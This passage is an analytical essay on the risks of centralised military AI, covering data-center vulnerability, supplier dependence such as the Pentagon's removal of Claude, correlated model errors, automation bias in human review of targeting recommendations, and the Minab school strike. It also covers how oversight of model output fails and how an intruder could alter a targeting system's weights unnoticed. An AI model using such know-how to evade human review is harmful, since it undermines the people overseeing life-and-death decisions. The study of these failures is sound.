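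A data center is also hard to hide and easy to disable. Its cooling units and generators often stand in the open, and the usual fences, cameras and guards are meant to stop intruders. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, suggested that data centers in the Middle East might need missile defenses. Interceptors used for this would not be available to protect other sites, such as airfields.

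Military use of data centers that also serve civilians adds a legal and moral problem. The March strikes disrupted several large Emirati banks, payment firms and a ride-hailing service, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. RUSI's researchers explain that a data center serving both civilian and military customers can be a lawful target if, among other conditions, the military benefit outweighs the civilian harm. But an attacker can seldom judge this reliably, because cloud companies do not publish who uses which building and work can move between buildings. An army that rents space in such a center may put the civilian customers at risk without either the army or the customers knowing.

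### Command posts in Ukraine

A force without a single AI system still concentrates people and information in command posts, and the war in Ukraine has shown how dangerous that is. About eighteen months into the full-scale invasion, Jan Kallberg, a former scientist at the US Army's cyber institute, cited a public list of confirmed Russian deaths in an article for CEPA, a Washington think tank. The list included six generals, 72 colonels, 176 lieutenant colonels and 349 majors. Kallberg wrote that most had died when Ukrainian forces found and destroyed their command posts, but he gave no breakdown by cause of death.

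A Russian regiment's command post usually holds 12 to 15 officers, and a battalion's holds about 10. Losing a command post can paralyze the unit, and some regiments were on their third or fourth set of leaders. According to Kallberg, radio and network traffic gives these posts away more than anything else, so commanders who constantly direct their subordinates are easier to find. Kallberg considers Western posts no better hidden, because they have many vehicles, wireless networks and noisy generators.

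Kallberg also argues that splitting a command post into two or three only creates more targets. It does create more targets, but the unit may still be able to fight after losing one. Suppose the enemy has an independent 20 percent chance of finding and destroying each post. A unit with one post has a 20 percent chance of losing its whole leadership. With three posts, the chance of losing at least one rises to 49 percent, but the chance of losing all three is only 0.8 percent. Splitting is worthwhile if any of the three can run the battle alone, but if each does a different part of the job, the unit has three single points of failure instead of one.

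Central analysis could reduce or add to this danger. Exercises by the 18th Airborne Corps suggested that software like Maven can shrink a staff, and a smaller staff needs fewer vehicles and generators near the front. However, a small post that constantly exchanges data with a distant server still transmits, and its staff may be unable to do the analysis themselves if the server fails. This would move the weak point from the command post to the data center, which is an improvement only if the data center is harder for the enemy to reach.

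### When the government dropped its own supplier

A force can lose access to an AI model it depends on without a physical attack. In July 2025 the AI company Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon that prohibited the use of its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. Anthropic refused on February 26, the day before Hegseth's deadline, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the later court opinion, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

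President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude. Hours later, the US command for the Middle East reportedly used it during the opening strikes on Iran to assess intelligence, identify targets and simulate battles. The model was so deeply built into the Pentagon's systems that removing it would take months, according to *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026).

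On March 6 the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed as soon as practical and within 180 days. In early June, a little over halfway through that period, the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

Anthropic challenged the Pentagon in two courts because the department had relied on two legal designations. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found one of them unlawful. Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) describes that case as illegal Pentagon action against the company for criticizing how AI is used. On September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority held that the department had ample support for treating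 Claude's continued presence in its systems as a national-security risk under a 2018 procurement law. The exclusion stood, and Anthropic was considering further review, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

The Pentagon would say that a supplier that limits how the military may use its product is a weak point, while a supplier would see that a customer can turn an agreed restriction into grounds for exclusion. An argument between a few people in Washington determined which model every unit could use, and a brigade commander who had found Claude useful had no say. SpaceX's speed limits on Ukrainian Starlink terminals likewise applied to every unit using them.

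The case is weaker evidence that losing a supplier cripples a force. The military kept the model through the first strikes, and no public account describes an operation that failed because the model was unavailable. A supplier's sudden bankruptcy or a cyberattack on it would not leave the military 180 days to prepare.

Replacing a model is also harder than swapping out a part, because programmers have written instructions to suit the old model's behaviour and officers may have learned which of its mistakes to look for. A new model may be more accurate overall but still fail where nobody is yet used to checking.

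### The Army's warning about its own prototype

A shared system must also keep out intruders. On September 5, 2025, Gabriele Chiulli, the US Army's chief technology officer, warned in an internal memo that the Army should treat an early version of Next Generation Command and Control as "very high risk". Reuters and Breaking Defense reported on the memo the following month. Any authorized user could potentially reach all the applications and data, regardless of clearance or need, and the Army could not properly see what users were doing. An intruder might therefore gain lasting access unnoticed.

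The memo also covered outside companies' software that the Army had not fully assessed. One application had 25 serious flaws in its code. Three others each had more than 200 flaws that still needed assessment.

The Army replied that the memo was part of its normal process for finding and ranking such problems, and that it had since dealt with the critical ones. Anduril, which leads the team building the prototype, called the findings an outdated snapshot. That is plausible for an early prototype that the Army was changing quickly, and the Army deserves credit because its own staff found the flaws. But outsiders can't easily check these assurances, which come from the Army and its contractor.

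Access controls matter more as a system grows. If a system has 10,000 users, and each account has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being compromised in a given month, the chance that at least one is compromised that month is 63 percent. A sensible designer assumes that an intruder will get in and therefore limits what each account can reach. Those limits conflict with the aim of showing everyone the full picture. A captain who can see the neighboring brigade's plans can coordinate with it better, but an enemy who steals the captain's password can read those plans too.

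An intruder could perhaps do more harm by altering the system than by stealing from it. In the earlier example of three ways across a river, the weight given to speed determined which one ranked first. An intruder who raised that weight could send every company to the ford, and nothing on the screen would look wrong.

### Twenty units and one model

Shared errors can happen without an enemy causing them. Suppose twenty units each must decide whether the object in front of it is a real missile launcher or a decoy. If each unit has its own analysts, who are wrong 10 percent of the time independently of the others, two units will be wrong on average. The chance that ten or more are wrong together is about 7 in a million.

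If all twenty units instead share one model that is wrong only 5 percent of the time, and each error affects every unit, the average number of units in error falls to one (5 percent of 20). But all twenty are now wrong at once 5 percent of the time, so a failure of ten or more units is about 7,000 times as likely as before.

Someone who looks only at accuracy would choose the shared model, and would be right if errors simply add up. Say each mistaken unit costs the force 1 point, and a failure of ten or more at once costs a further *C* points, because it opens a gap nobody can fill. The separate analysts cost 2 points on average, since the second kind of loss almost never happens to them. The shared model costs

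0.05 × (20 + *C*) = 1 + 0.05*C*

The two are equal when *C* is about 20, so the separate analysts are the better choice if twenty simultaneous mistakes do more than twice as much harm as twenty mistakes on different days. That may often not be the case for supply requests, but it could easily be for an air defense network that mistakes a real attack for decoys.

Units can use the shared model and check its output, instead of either using it unchecked or doing without it. If each unit independently catches some of the model's mistakes, the results change a great deal.

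| | Average number of units wrong | Chance that ten or more are wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Separate analysts, each wrong 10% of the time | 2 | 0.0007% |
| Shared model, wrong 5% of the time, nobody checks | 1 | 5% |
| Shared model, each unit catches half its mistakes | 0.5 | 2.9% |
| Shared model, each unit catches 80% of its mistakes | 0.2 | 0.013% |

If units catch 80 percent of the model's errors, they make far fewer errors than under either of the first two arrangements, and a general failure becomes rare again. Catching 50 percent barely reduces the risk of a general failure, because about ten of the twenty units are still wrong whenever the model is. The table also assumes that units never reject good advice, though real units would sometimes do so.

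The comparison favours the separate analysts by treating them as independent. Twenty staffs with the same training and manuals are not really independent, and one good decoy design may fool most of them. Shared training can cause shared errors even without computers. French commanders in 1940, for example, had all learned the doctrine of methodical battle. An army that wants independent judgment has to encourage it, whether or not it uses AI.

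### Do different models make different mistakes?

Available measurements suggest that using several models reduces the risk of shared errors less than one would hope. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. On a question with four options, two models choosing at random among the wrong answers would match a third of the time.

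Models from the same company tended to err together, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies and had different designs. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) likewise found that models' mistakes became more alike as their capabilities increased. One likely reason is that companies train on much of the same text.

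Some of this agreement may come from errors in the tests. If an answer key is wrong, every good model will be marked wrong for giving the same correct answer. The studies tested models from 2025 or earlier on written questions, and no one has published a comparable measurement for military systems that identify vehicles or rank targets. The images used to train those systems may have less in common than the internet text used to train language models, or more if several suppliers use the same government collection.

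Two models can be a useful check on each other even when their errors are correlated. Suppose each is wrong in 5 percent of cases and a person reviews every case on which they disagree. If their errors were independent and each error were equally likely to be any of three wrong answers, they would agree on a wrong answer in about 0.08 percent of cases. If the same cases tend to be hard for both, they might both be wrong in 2 percent of cases and give the same wrong answer in 60 percent of those. The check would then miss errors in 1.2 percent of all cases, which is about fourteen times as many as with independent errors but only about a quarter of the errors a single model would make.

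The second model also creates work, because under these assumptions the two disagree in 6.8 percent of cases. A headquarters handling 1,000 detections a day would have to examine 68 of them. The person doing so would need better information than either model had. Two models that read the same database will also both repeat a stale entry, such as the one at Minab, without disagreeing.

### Easier to defend, monitor and patch

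Advocates of central systems have a good reply to much of this criticism. Twenty units with their own servers need twenty teams to maintain and protect them, and few battalions have a computer security expert. A central team can watch all the traffic and notice a login that no single battalion would recognize as unusual. When it finds a flaw, it can fix it for every unit. The overnight retraining that helped American software recognize Russian columns worked this way.

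Distributed systems can also fail together. If all twenty units run the same program on their own machines, one flaw exposes them all, and some may keep running the old version for weeks after a fix exists. A central system has the same common-mode failure, but its main advantage is that one repair reaches every unit. Separate hardware prevents one fire from disabling every unit's system, but the units need different software and data to avoid sharing the same errors.

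The system that distributes software fixes can also distribute faults. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a defective update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within about an hour and a half, but staff had to repair many of the machines by hand. An army can reduce this risk by sending each update to one brigade a day before the others. However, urgent fixes then reach the other brigades a day later, and the enemy may be using the flaw in the meantime.

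The case for relying on a skilled central team is strongest for ordinary attacks and bugs, which are common and which such a team will handle better than a battalion. It is weaker for a rare failure that gets past the team, because every unit then has it. An army can't settle the matter by counting past incidents, since a well-run central system might have an excellent record before a failure that affects every unit.

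### What redundancy can buy

A backup helps only if it survives whatever destroyed the original. The AWS zones had separate power and cooling but were in range of the same drones. The Pentagon's $9 billion cloud contract includes Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, which could protect it if one company failed. But if Maven runs only on Amazon's servers, the other three companies can't take over until someone has installed it on their servers, copied the data and tested the result. Claude also ran on AWS for some military work, so the model and the main targeting system depended on the same cloud even though they came from different companies.

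The age of the copy matters too. A spare data centre in another region that receives new data every six hours could be six hours behind when it takes over. That delay would be acceptable for a maintenance schedule but would make a map of enemy positions useless. Continuous copying solves this, but it needs more bandwidth and also copies errors and an intruder's changes. A careful designer would therefore keep older versions too, so that staff can restore one from before the damage.

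Second suppliers have similar limits. The Pentagon could probably have switched from Claude much faster if it had already tested a replacement in the same systems. But keeping two models ready means paying for two sets of security reviews and tests, and giving staff practice with both. For a program that summarizes routine reports, avoiding months of delay might not be worth that expense. The expense is easier to justify for the few functions that a force could not do without in its first week of war, provided someone has listed them. An army also can't arrange backups for dependencies it doesn't know about, and RUSI's researchers doubt that most governments know which critical services depend on which data centers.

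The most independent backup may be a person with a different source of information. A company that can see the supposed launcher through binoculars does not share the model's training data, supplier or servers. It may be less accurate on average than the model, but it makes different mistakes, and in the table above that difference turns a general failure back into a few scattered errors. The benefit depends on the company making its own observation before it accepts what the screen shows.

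## Do people check what the machine recommends?

A company with binoculars can catch a faulty model's mistakes only if someone looks through them before firing. In the earlier example of twenty units sharing one model, the risk of a general failure depended on how many of the model's mistakes each unit caught. Military officials stress that a person approves every strike. Psychologists have studied for about thirty years how often people overseeing a machine catch its mistakes. The early research was mainly in aviation, and a few researchers have recently run experiments with soldiers.

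### Accepting bad advice and rejecting good advice

Automation bias is accepting a machine's advice when other evidence should have led one to reject it, and algorithm aversion is rejecting advice one should have accepted. Suppose software labels a vehicle as a missile launcher. An analyst who approves the label even though the image shows a row of bus windows has shown automation bias. If the image clearly shows a launcher and the software has tested well, an analyst who rejects the label because it came from a computer has shown algorithm aversion.

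Automation bias can also make people miss things. Psychologists call it an error of commission when someone acts on wrong advice, and an error of omission when someone overlooks a danger because the machine gave no alert.

Approval rates don't show whether people check the machine's recommendations, because a high rate can reflect a good system or a careless reviewer. Experimenters therefore ask participants for a judgment before showing them any advice. They then give participants advice that they have made right or wrong, and participants can change their answer or keep it.

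| | The advice is right | The advice is wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The person follows it | Correct use | Automation bias |
| The person rejects it | Algorithm aversion | Correct rejection |

Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, argue that trusting the machine too much and trusting it too little may need different remedies. The same analyst can be too trusting with one image and too suspicious with the next, so training that reduces one error may not reduce the other.

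### Cockpits, Patriot batteries and the Vincennes

In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. The computer was very reliable but not perfect. People who had the computer missed problems that it did not report, and followed its wrong advice even when other instruments, which were always correct, contradicted that advice. People without the computer did better at the monitoring task.

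The best-known military case involves the Patriot, the U.S. Army's air defense missile system. Its radar and computer detect and identify targets and calculate where to intercept them. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* quotes the manufacturer as describing "automated operations" that a person can override. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriots shot down a British Tornado and a U.S. Navy F/A-18, killing three people. Breaking Defense puts total launches at 11, so nearly one in five hit a friendly aircraft.

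*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes the accidents partly to failures in the Patriot's tracking and in the equipment meant to tell friend from enemy, and partly to an established practice of relying on the automated settings. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on the Patriot for 35 years, concluded that an inadequately trained crew makes it "a de facto fully automated system". But the crews had a reason to trust it, because a real missile would have reached them quickly and overriding a correct warning could have killed them.

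A Navy crew made the opposite mistake in 1988, when the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis combat system showed the aircraft climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending toward them, as an attacking fighter might. Kahn and colleagues cite the case as an example of people under extreme stress rejecting correct output in favor of their own wrong judgment.

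Aegis and Patriot both automate much of air defense, but the Navy and the Army trained their crews and wrote their procedures differently. *Summary AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from Georgetown University's research center CSET, compares the two and concludes that an organization's doctrine, training and certification can build over-reliance into how it uses a technology. Good practice can reduce over-reliance, but the Vincennes shows that it doesn't prevent every accident.

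### Nine thousand people identify airplanes

Horowitz and Kahn ran the largest of the recent experiments, with about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. In Russia and China they surveyed only city dwellers. Participants learned to tell their own country's military airplanes from an adversary's by the shape of the wings and tail. They practiced on five pictures, with immediate feedback, and then had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each of ten more. In the harder pictures, one feature was completely hidden.

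After giving a first answer, participants in most conditions received a recommendation and could change their answer. The experimenters randomly varied whether the recommendation came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it was right, and whether the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested, which made eight conditions. In a ninth, participants received no recommendation and their first answer stood.

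People switched in 23 percent of the rounds that allowed it. When the adviser was an AI, the rate depended on their knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it. People with the least background switched about 20 percent of the time. The rate rose to 25 percent among those with some background and fell to 16 percent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it.

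Other influences were small. With an AI adviser, harder pictures raised switching by about 3.5 percentage points, and the description "extensive testing and training" raised it by 1.7 points. Each practice picture a participant had identified correctly lowered it by 1.1 points.

The switching rate measures how much people relied on the advice, but switching from a wrong answer to a right one is a good use of it. So the curve alone can't show that people with a little AI background made more mistakes. The experimenters also couldn't assign people an AI background, so those with the most may have differed in other ways. There were few of them, and only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both factual questions about AI correctly.

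The participants were also bad at the task. On average they identified 2.65 of the five practice pictures correctly, and guessing would have got them 2.5. People who are nearly guessing have good reason to listen to an adviser, but a trained image analyst could lose more accuracy by doing so.

### What the West Point comparison found

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to cadets at West Point, who were about to become Army officers. Of the 529 cadets invited, 236 completed it, for a tiny amount of course credit. The researchers compared them with the 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The main analysis covered only the easier pictures, in which participants could see enough to check the AI's advice.

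| | Public | Cadets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Practice pictures identified correctly | 52% | 77% |
| Switched to wrong AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Switched to wrong AI advice, as a share of rounds in which it was wrong (adjusted estimate) | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Did not switch when AI advice was right, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 45.1% | 44.4% |

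The third row is the most relevant to a targeting cell because it shows what happened when the machine was wrong. It also adjusts for practice scores, AI background, trust in AI, age and sex. The cadets' rate was less than half the public's, and the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

Cadets also paid more attention to the quality of the adviser than the young members of the public did. Cadets switched in 8.5 percent of rounds when told the adviser had been tested extensively and in 4.6 percent when told it had not, and whether the adviser was human made little difference. The corresponding figures for the public were 11.7 and 11.4 percent. Kahn and colleagues take this as evidence that the cadets' trust was better calibrated, meaning that it matched what they had reason to expect of the system.

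In the experiment, however, the advice was right or wrong at random, whichever description the participant read, so the description was no guide to its accuracy. The cadets responded sensibly to a claim about quality, but the test doesn't show whether they would have noticed that the claim was false. An officer who receives software with a contractor's assurance of thorough testing would need to notice if that assurance were false.

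The aversion figures need more caution. Kahn and colleagues describe the analysis as limited to advice that contradicted the participant's first answer, but it seems to include rounds in which the participant and the AI already agreed. The 702 members of the public each saw five easier pictures, with AI advice in four of nine conditions. That gives 702 × 5 × 4/9 = 1,560 rounds with advice, whether or not the advice contradicted the first answer, but the analysis has 1,592. A cadet who identified the airplane correctly and then received correct advice would therefore count as averse despite having no reason to switch. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that not switching can reflect confidence in one's own answer as well as distrust of the system.

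Members of the public were more often wrong before they saw the advice, so they had fewer chances to abandon a right answer for wrong advice. Correcting for this would probably widen the gap in automation bias.

The reason the cadets did better is less clear. They study military technology and responsible use of AI, and their AI knowledge scores were nearly twice as high. But the AI background score didn't predict who followed wrong advice once the analysis accounted for which group a person was in. The cadets were also volunteers from one American academy, tested three years after a comparison group from nine countries. Horowitz told Defense One that the results suggest training could work, and that the cadets' training was "probably not representative of the average military right now" (*West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds*, 2026). A direct test would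 assign some cadets to the training at random and compare them with the rest.

### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

*Black Box Warfare* (*Journal of Conflict Resolution*, July 2026), by Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky, comes closer to real targeting. The researchers reconstructed the interface and functions of an AI decision-support system used in military targeting and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. According to the University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, they wanted to know whether people deciding on a simulated strike would defer more to intelligence from an AI or from human analysts.

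Study participants were more willing to approve strikes when the intelligence came from people than when it came from AI. The difference was greater when the strike would cause a lot of harm to civilians and their property. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026), written by one of the study's three researchers, reports that more detailed information eliminated the difference and that the study found no evidence of automation bias. According to a reader's notes in the comments on Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), this information was three points of source data behind each recommendation. People who felt more vengeful toward the enemy approved more strikes, according to the same notes, as did men and political conservatives.

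This is the best evidence against the assumption that soldiers automatically defer to computers, because the participants were military personnel and the decision involved killing. But unlike the airplane experiments, it compares approvals by source, which shows whom people trust more but not whether they can tell a good recommendation from a bad one. Caution toward an AI is an error only if the AI's information is at least as good as the human officer's. Shereshevsky's essay also reports the direction of the differences but not their size, so readers can't tell whether aversion to AI would change one strike decision in fifty or one in three.

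In another experiment with simulated lethal decisions, by contrast, participants deferred too much to an AI's advice even after explicit warnings about its limitations, the Houston Herald reports. They were less likely to change their minds, however, if they had first identified the target as a civilian. Both experiments suggest that people resist a machine's advice more when following it could kill civilians, but they don't establish how soldiers would behave weeks into a campaign.

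### From the experiment to the targeting cell

The experiments that ask participants for their own judgment before showing them the advice may make them more careful than they would be at work. A person who has just called an airplane friendly can compare that judgment with the advice. Users of Maven typically begin with a yellow box that the computer has already drawn, so they have no earlier judgment of their own to compare it with.

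Real reviewers also have less time. The Stanford Daily's *There is no battlefield exception to human-centered AI* (2026) reports that in research at the University of Pennsylvania, a 30-second limit roughly tripled the odds that people would go along with a faulty AI. For someone who accepts 20 percent of bad advice without a limit, tripling the odds from 1 to 4 to 3 to 4 would raise that share to about 43 percent. The result needs to be confirmed with trained soldiers, but targets that can drive away create this kind of time pressure.

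Repetition may matter even more. The airplane test had ten rounds and took cadets about 12 minutes, and about half the advice was wrong. If a targeting system is right 95 percent of the time, 19 out of 20 checks find no error. David Lyell and Enrico Coiera reviewed earlier research and found that people made more automation-bias errors when an aid was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Making a system more accurate can therefore make people worse at catching its remaining errors. Defense One (2026) describes a similar pattern in research at Wharton, where people using language models spent less and less time scrutinizing the results. An opinion article, Military Times' *The military’s fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026), argues that nobody can concentrate on a job that is mostly approving. Fatigue would add to this, but none of the three main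 experiments tested people at the end of a night shift.

Participants in the experiments decided alone, but rank and shared displays involve other people in a military decision. Suppose a captain opens the common map and sees a suspected launcher that has been there for ten minutes. The brigade commander has marked it as urgent, and two neighboring battalions have seen it without objecting. The captain may take the battalions' silence as a sign that someone has checked, while the battalions assume that the captain will. To reject the software's recommendation, the captain would also have to contradict a superior.

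Blame can have the same effect. The Australian Army Research Centre describes a concern that soldiers will take less care to prevent errors if they can blame the machine for them. An officer who overrides correct advice may have to explain the decision alone. The Israeli results suggest that fear of killing civilians can outweigh these incentives, at least in an experiment.

Reviewers also can't check what the system doesn't show them, as in the river-crossing example. In *The Triage Trap*, Talbert (2026) warns that AI can determine which options reach a commander before the commander weighs anything. The airplane experiments couldn't measure what reviewers miss when a system filters their options, because participants always answered before they saw any advice.

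Conflicting accounts from Gaza show how hard it is to judge actual practice. The Israeli publications +972 and Local Call reported that an AI system called Lavender marked suspected militants for attack, and that human review was cursory, sometimes taking about 20 seconds. Fortune covered their report and the Israeli military's denial in April 2024. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* attributes the short checks to automation bias, pressure to produce targets, and fatigue. In September 2026 the military again insisted that highly trained people, not AI, make its targeting decisions, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IDF targeting decision made by highly trained human operatives, not AI*.

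Even if the 20-second figure is right, automation bias may not be the main explanation. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of hurried operators were probably wrong, and that Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders had chosen to accept. If a commander decides that a 90 percent chance of a correct identification is enough, an officer who approves a target at that level is following policy. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, criticizes policy more harshly, arguing that AI gave mass bombardment the appearance of thousands of legally defensible decisions. Teaching junior officers about automation bias would do little to change a standard their superiors set.

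### How many mistakes get through?

Suppose a system makes 300 recommendations a day and 5 percent of them, or 15, are wrong. Reviewers who catch 60 percent of the errors let 6 through each day, while reviewers who catch 20 percent let 12 through. Over a 30-day month, the second group lets through 180 more errors, even though a person reviews every recommendation in both cases.

The number that gets through is

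recommendations × error rate × (1 − catch rate)

Better software may therefore reduce mistaken strikes by less than it reduces the model's errors. If a new model halves the error rate to 2.5 percent, it makes 7.5 errors a day. But if reviewers come to trust it and their catch rate falls from 60 to 20 percent, 6 errors a day still get through, as many as before.

Reviewers who catch more errors may also reject more good advice. Suppose the stricter reviewers reject 10 percent of the 285 correct recommendations and the more lenient ones reject 2 percent.

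| | Lenient reviewers | Strict reviewers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of errors caught | 20% | 60% |
| Wrong recommendations approved per day | 12 | 6 |
| Correct recommendations rejected per day | 5.7 | 28.5 |

Strict review prevents 6 wrong approvals but causes 22.8 wrong rejections. It is worthwhile if a wrong approval does more than 3.8 times as much harm as a wrong rejection (22.8 ÷ 6). The ratio is surely higher for a strike near a school. It may be lower for sending a drone to look at a field, since the worst result is a wasted flight. An army that applies the same standard of review to both will either approve strikes too carelessly or take too long to send drones.

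The workload limits how carefully reviewers can check each target. At 20 seconds each, 300 reviews take an hour and 40 minutes. At five minutes each, they take 25 hours, or just over three eight-hour shifts. Shereshevsky compares a hypothetical human-led process that identifies 100 lawful targets in a year with an AI that produces 50 a day, about 180 times as many. To spend the same time on each target, a force would need 180 times the reviewing hours or would have to ignore most of the targets.

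### Training, explanations, friction and a second reviewer

The cadets' results and Hawley's experience with Patriot crews provide some support for training. Practice with a particular system's mistakes, such as confusing certain vehicles or failing in certain weather, is probably more useful than general lessons about AI. An officer who knows that a model often mistakes fuel trucks for launchers can look for the differences. This knowledge goes out of date when a supplier changes the model, so crews would need new practice after a major update.

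A headquarters could also plant known errors among the recommendations to measure how many its reviewers catch. Airport security services already insert images of fake weapons into X-ray scans of bags. Ten planted errors a day would give 300 in a month, enough to estimate a catch rate of 60 percent to within about six percentage points. Planting errors would also give reviewers a reason to keep checking. In a live targeting system, a false target planted as a test must never reach a weapon, so it would be safer to start with exercises or recorded data.

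Explanations are a less reliable remedy. *Black Box Warfare* found that they reduced aversion and led to more thoughtful evaluations. But if reviewers already accept too much, explanations that make them more willing to approve could worsen the problem. An explanation such as "The shape and heat pattern match a launcher" gives a reviewer a reason to agree, while "Two satellite images, the latest taken 14 months ago" gives the reviewer something to check. The second kind might have exposed the outdated information in the Minab case, where some reports blamed over-reliance on AI. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that the best designs encourage people to verify the output independently, while simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust.

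Deliberate friction means making approval slower or harder on purpose. The most promising version, taken from the experiments, asks reviewers for their own identification before showing them the computer's. It also records disagreements, so a headquarters could see whether people ever change the outcome. But one extra minute on each of 300 daily recommendations adds up to five hours, and a launcher may leave in the meantime. If 30 of the 300 involve serious risk to civilians, reviewers could use the same five hours to give each of those ten extra minutes. The system would have to identify the risky cases correctly, though, and a school it had mislabeled as a barracks would not get the extra time.

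A second review could catch more errors than any of these, but only if both reviewers are careful and work independently. Starting from 15 errors a day, two people who each catch 60 percent would let through 15 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 2.4. Two who each catch 20 percent would let through 9.6, more than the 6 that one careful reviewer would let through alone. If the first reviewer catches 60 percent, but the second sees that a colonel has already approved the target and so catches only 20 percent of the remaining errors, 4.8 get through instead of 2.4.

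Independence therefore requires hiding the first decision from the second reviewer and, where possible, giving that person a different source, such as a new drone image. The force also needs a rule for disagreements. If either reviewer can veto a recommendation, and each rejects 10 percent of the good ones, the force loses 19 percent of them, or about 54 a day. Sending disagreements to a third person would save many of these but would require more staff and add delay. That is impractical for most of the 300 recommendations, but a force could do it for a fixed target such as a building, which will still be there in an hour.

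## The Minab school strike: a test of the rival explanations

A building does not move, so a force has time to check it twice before attacking. On February 28, 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and its grounds. The attack was the deadliest reported strike of the war, according to 95.5 WSB's *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (2026). American planners apparently mistook the school for part of the military base next door. Evidence that it was a school had existed for years, some of it in the US military's own files.

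Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* gives the most careful count of the dead. Airwars identified 157 people by name, including 123 children, all 13 or younger, and 26 school staff, and puts the total between 157 and 168. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 teachers died, a total of 182.

### How the school stayed on the target list

Because the Pentagon hasn't published its investigation, the public account of the decisions rests mostly on anonymous officials, often at second hand.

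In 2013, satellite images showed the school building in the same compound as a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, which answers to the country's supreme leader. Images from 2016 showed a fence between the two and a separate entrance for the school, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), which summarizes CNN's reporting. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarizes a Bloomberg investigation that dates the finished walls to 2017. A satellite image from 2018 showed painted walls, a soccer pitch and playground markings.

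An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. The tool had no link to MIDB, the official database that the military uses to develop targets, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which cites a Los Angeles Times report. MIDB dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual data entry. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule. Staff reviewed the building more than once, but nobody changed the entry.

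Officers at Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, then created the target's coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. The New York Times reported this in March as a preliminary finding of the military's investigation, and Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) repeats it.

Officials had at least one more chance to catch the mistake. Three sources told CNN that the target-development platform had built-in alerts about old intelligence, and that senior officials bypassed repeated warnings that it needed to be verified again, for "expediency". Analysts could not update everything before the strikes began.

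It is unclear whether two later checks took place. Reviewers normally recheck targets in the 24 to 48 hours before such a strike, and if something seems odd, they can request a software comparison of old and new satellite images. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, could not establish whether anyone requested this comparison at Minab. Commanders can also order "target vetting", an optional check of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable, but it is unclear whether Central Command ordered it.

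After that, nobody could have noticed the error. A Tomahawk flies to coordinates that planners have chosen, and its launch crew cannot see the building it will hit. Newer versions can be redirected in flight, but someone would have to know of a reason to do so.

### An investigation the public hasn't seen

Reuters reported on March 5 that an initial internal military inquiry had found US forces likely responsible (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). A formal investigation followed within days (Michigan Public, *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school*, 2026). President Trump nevertheless said in June, "I don't think it was us."

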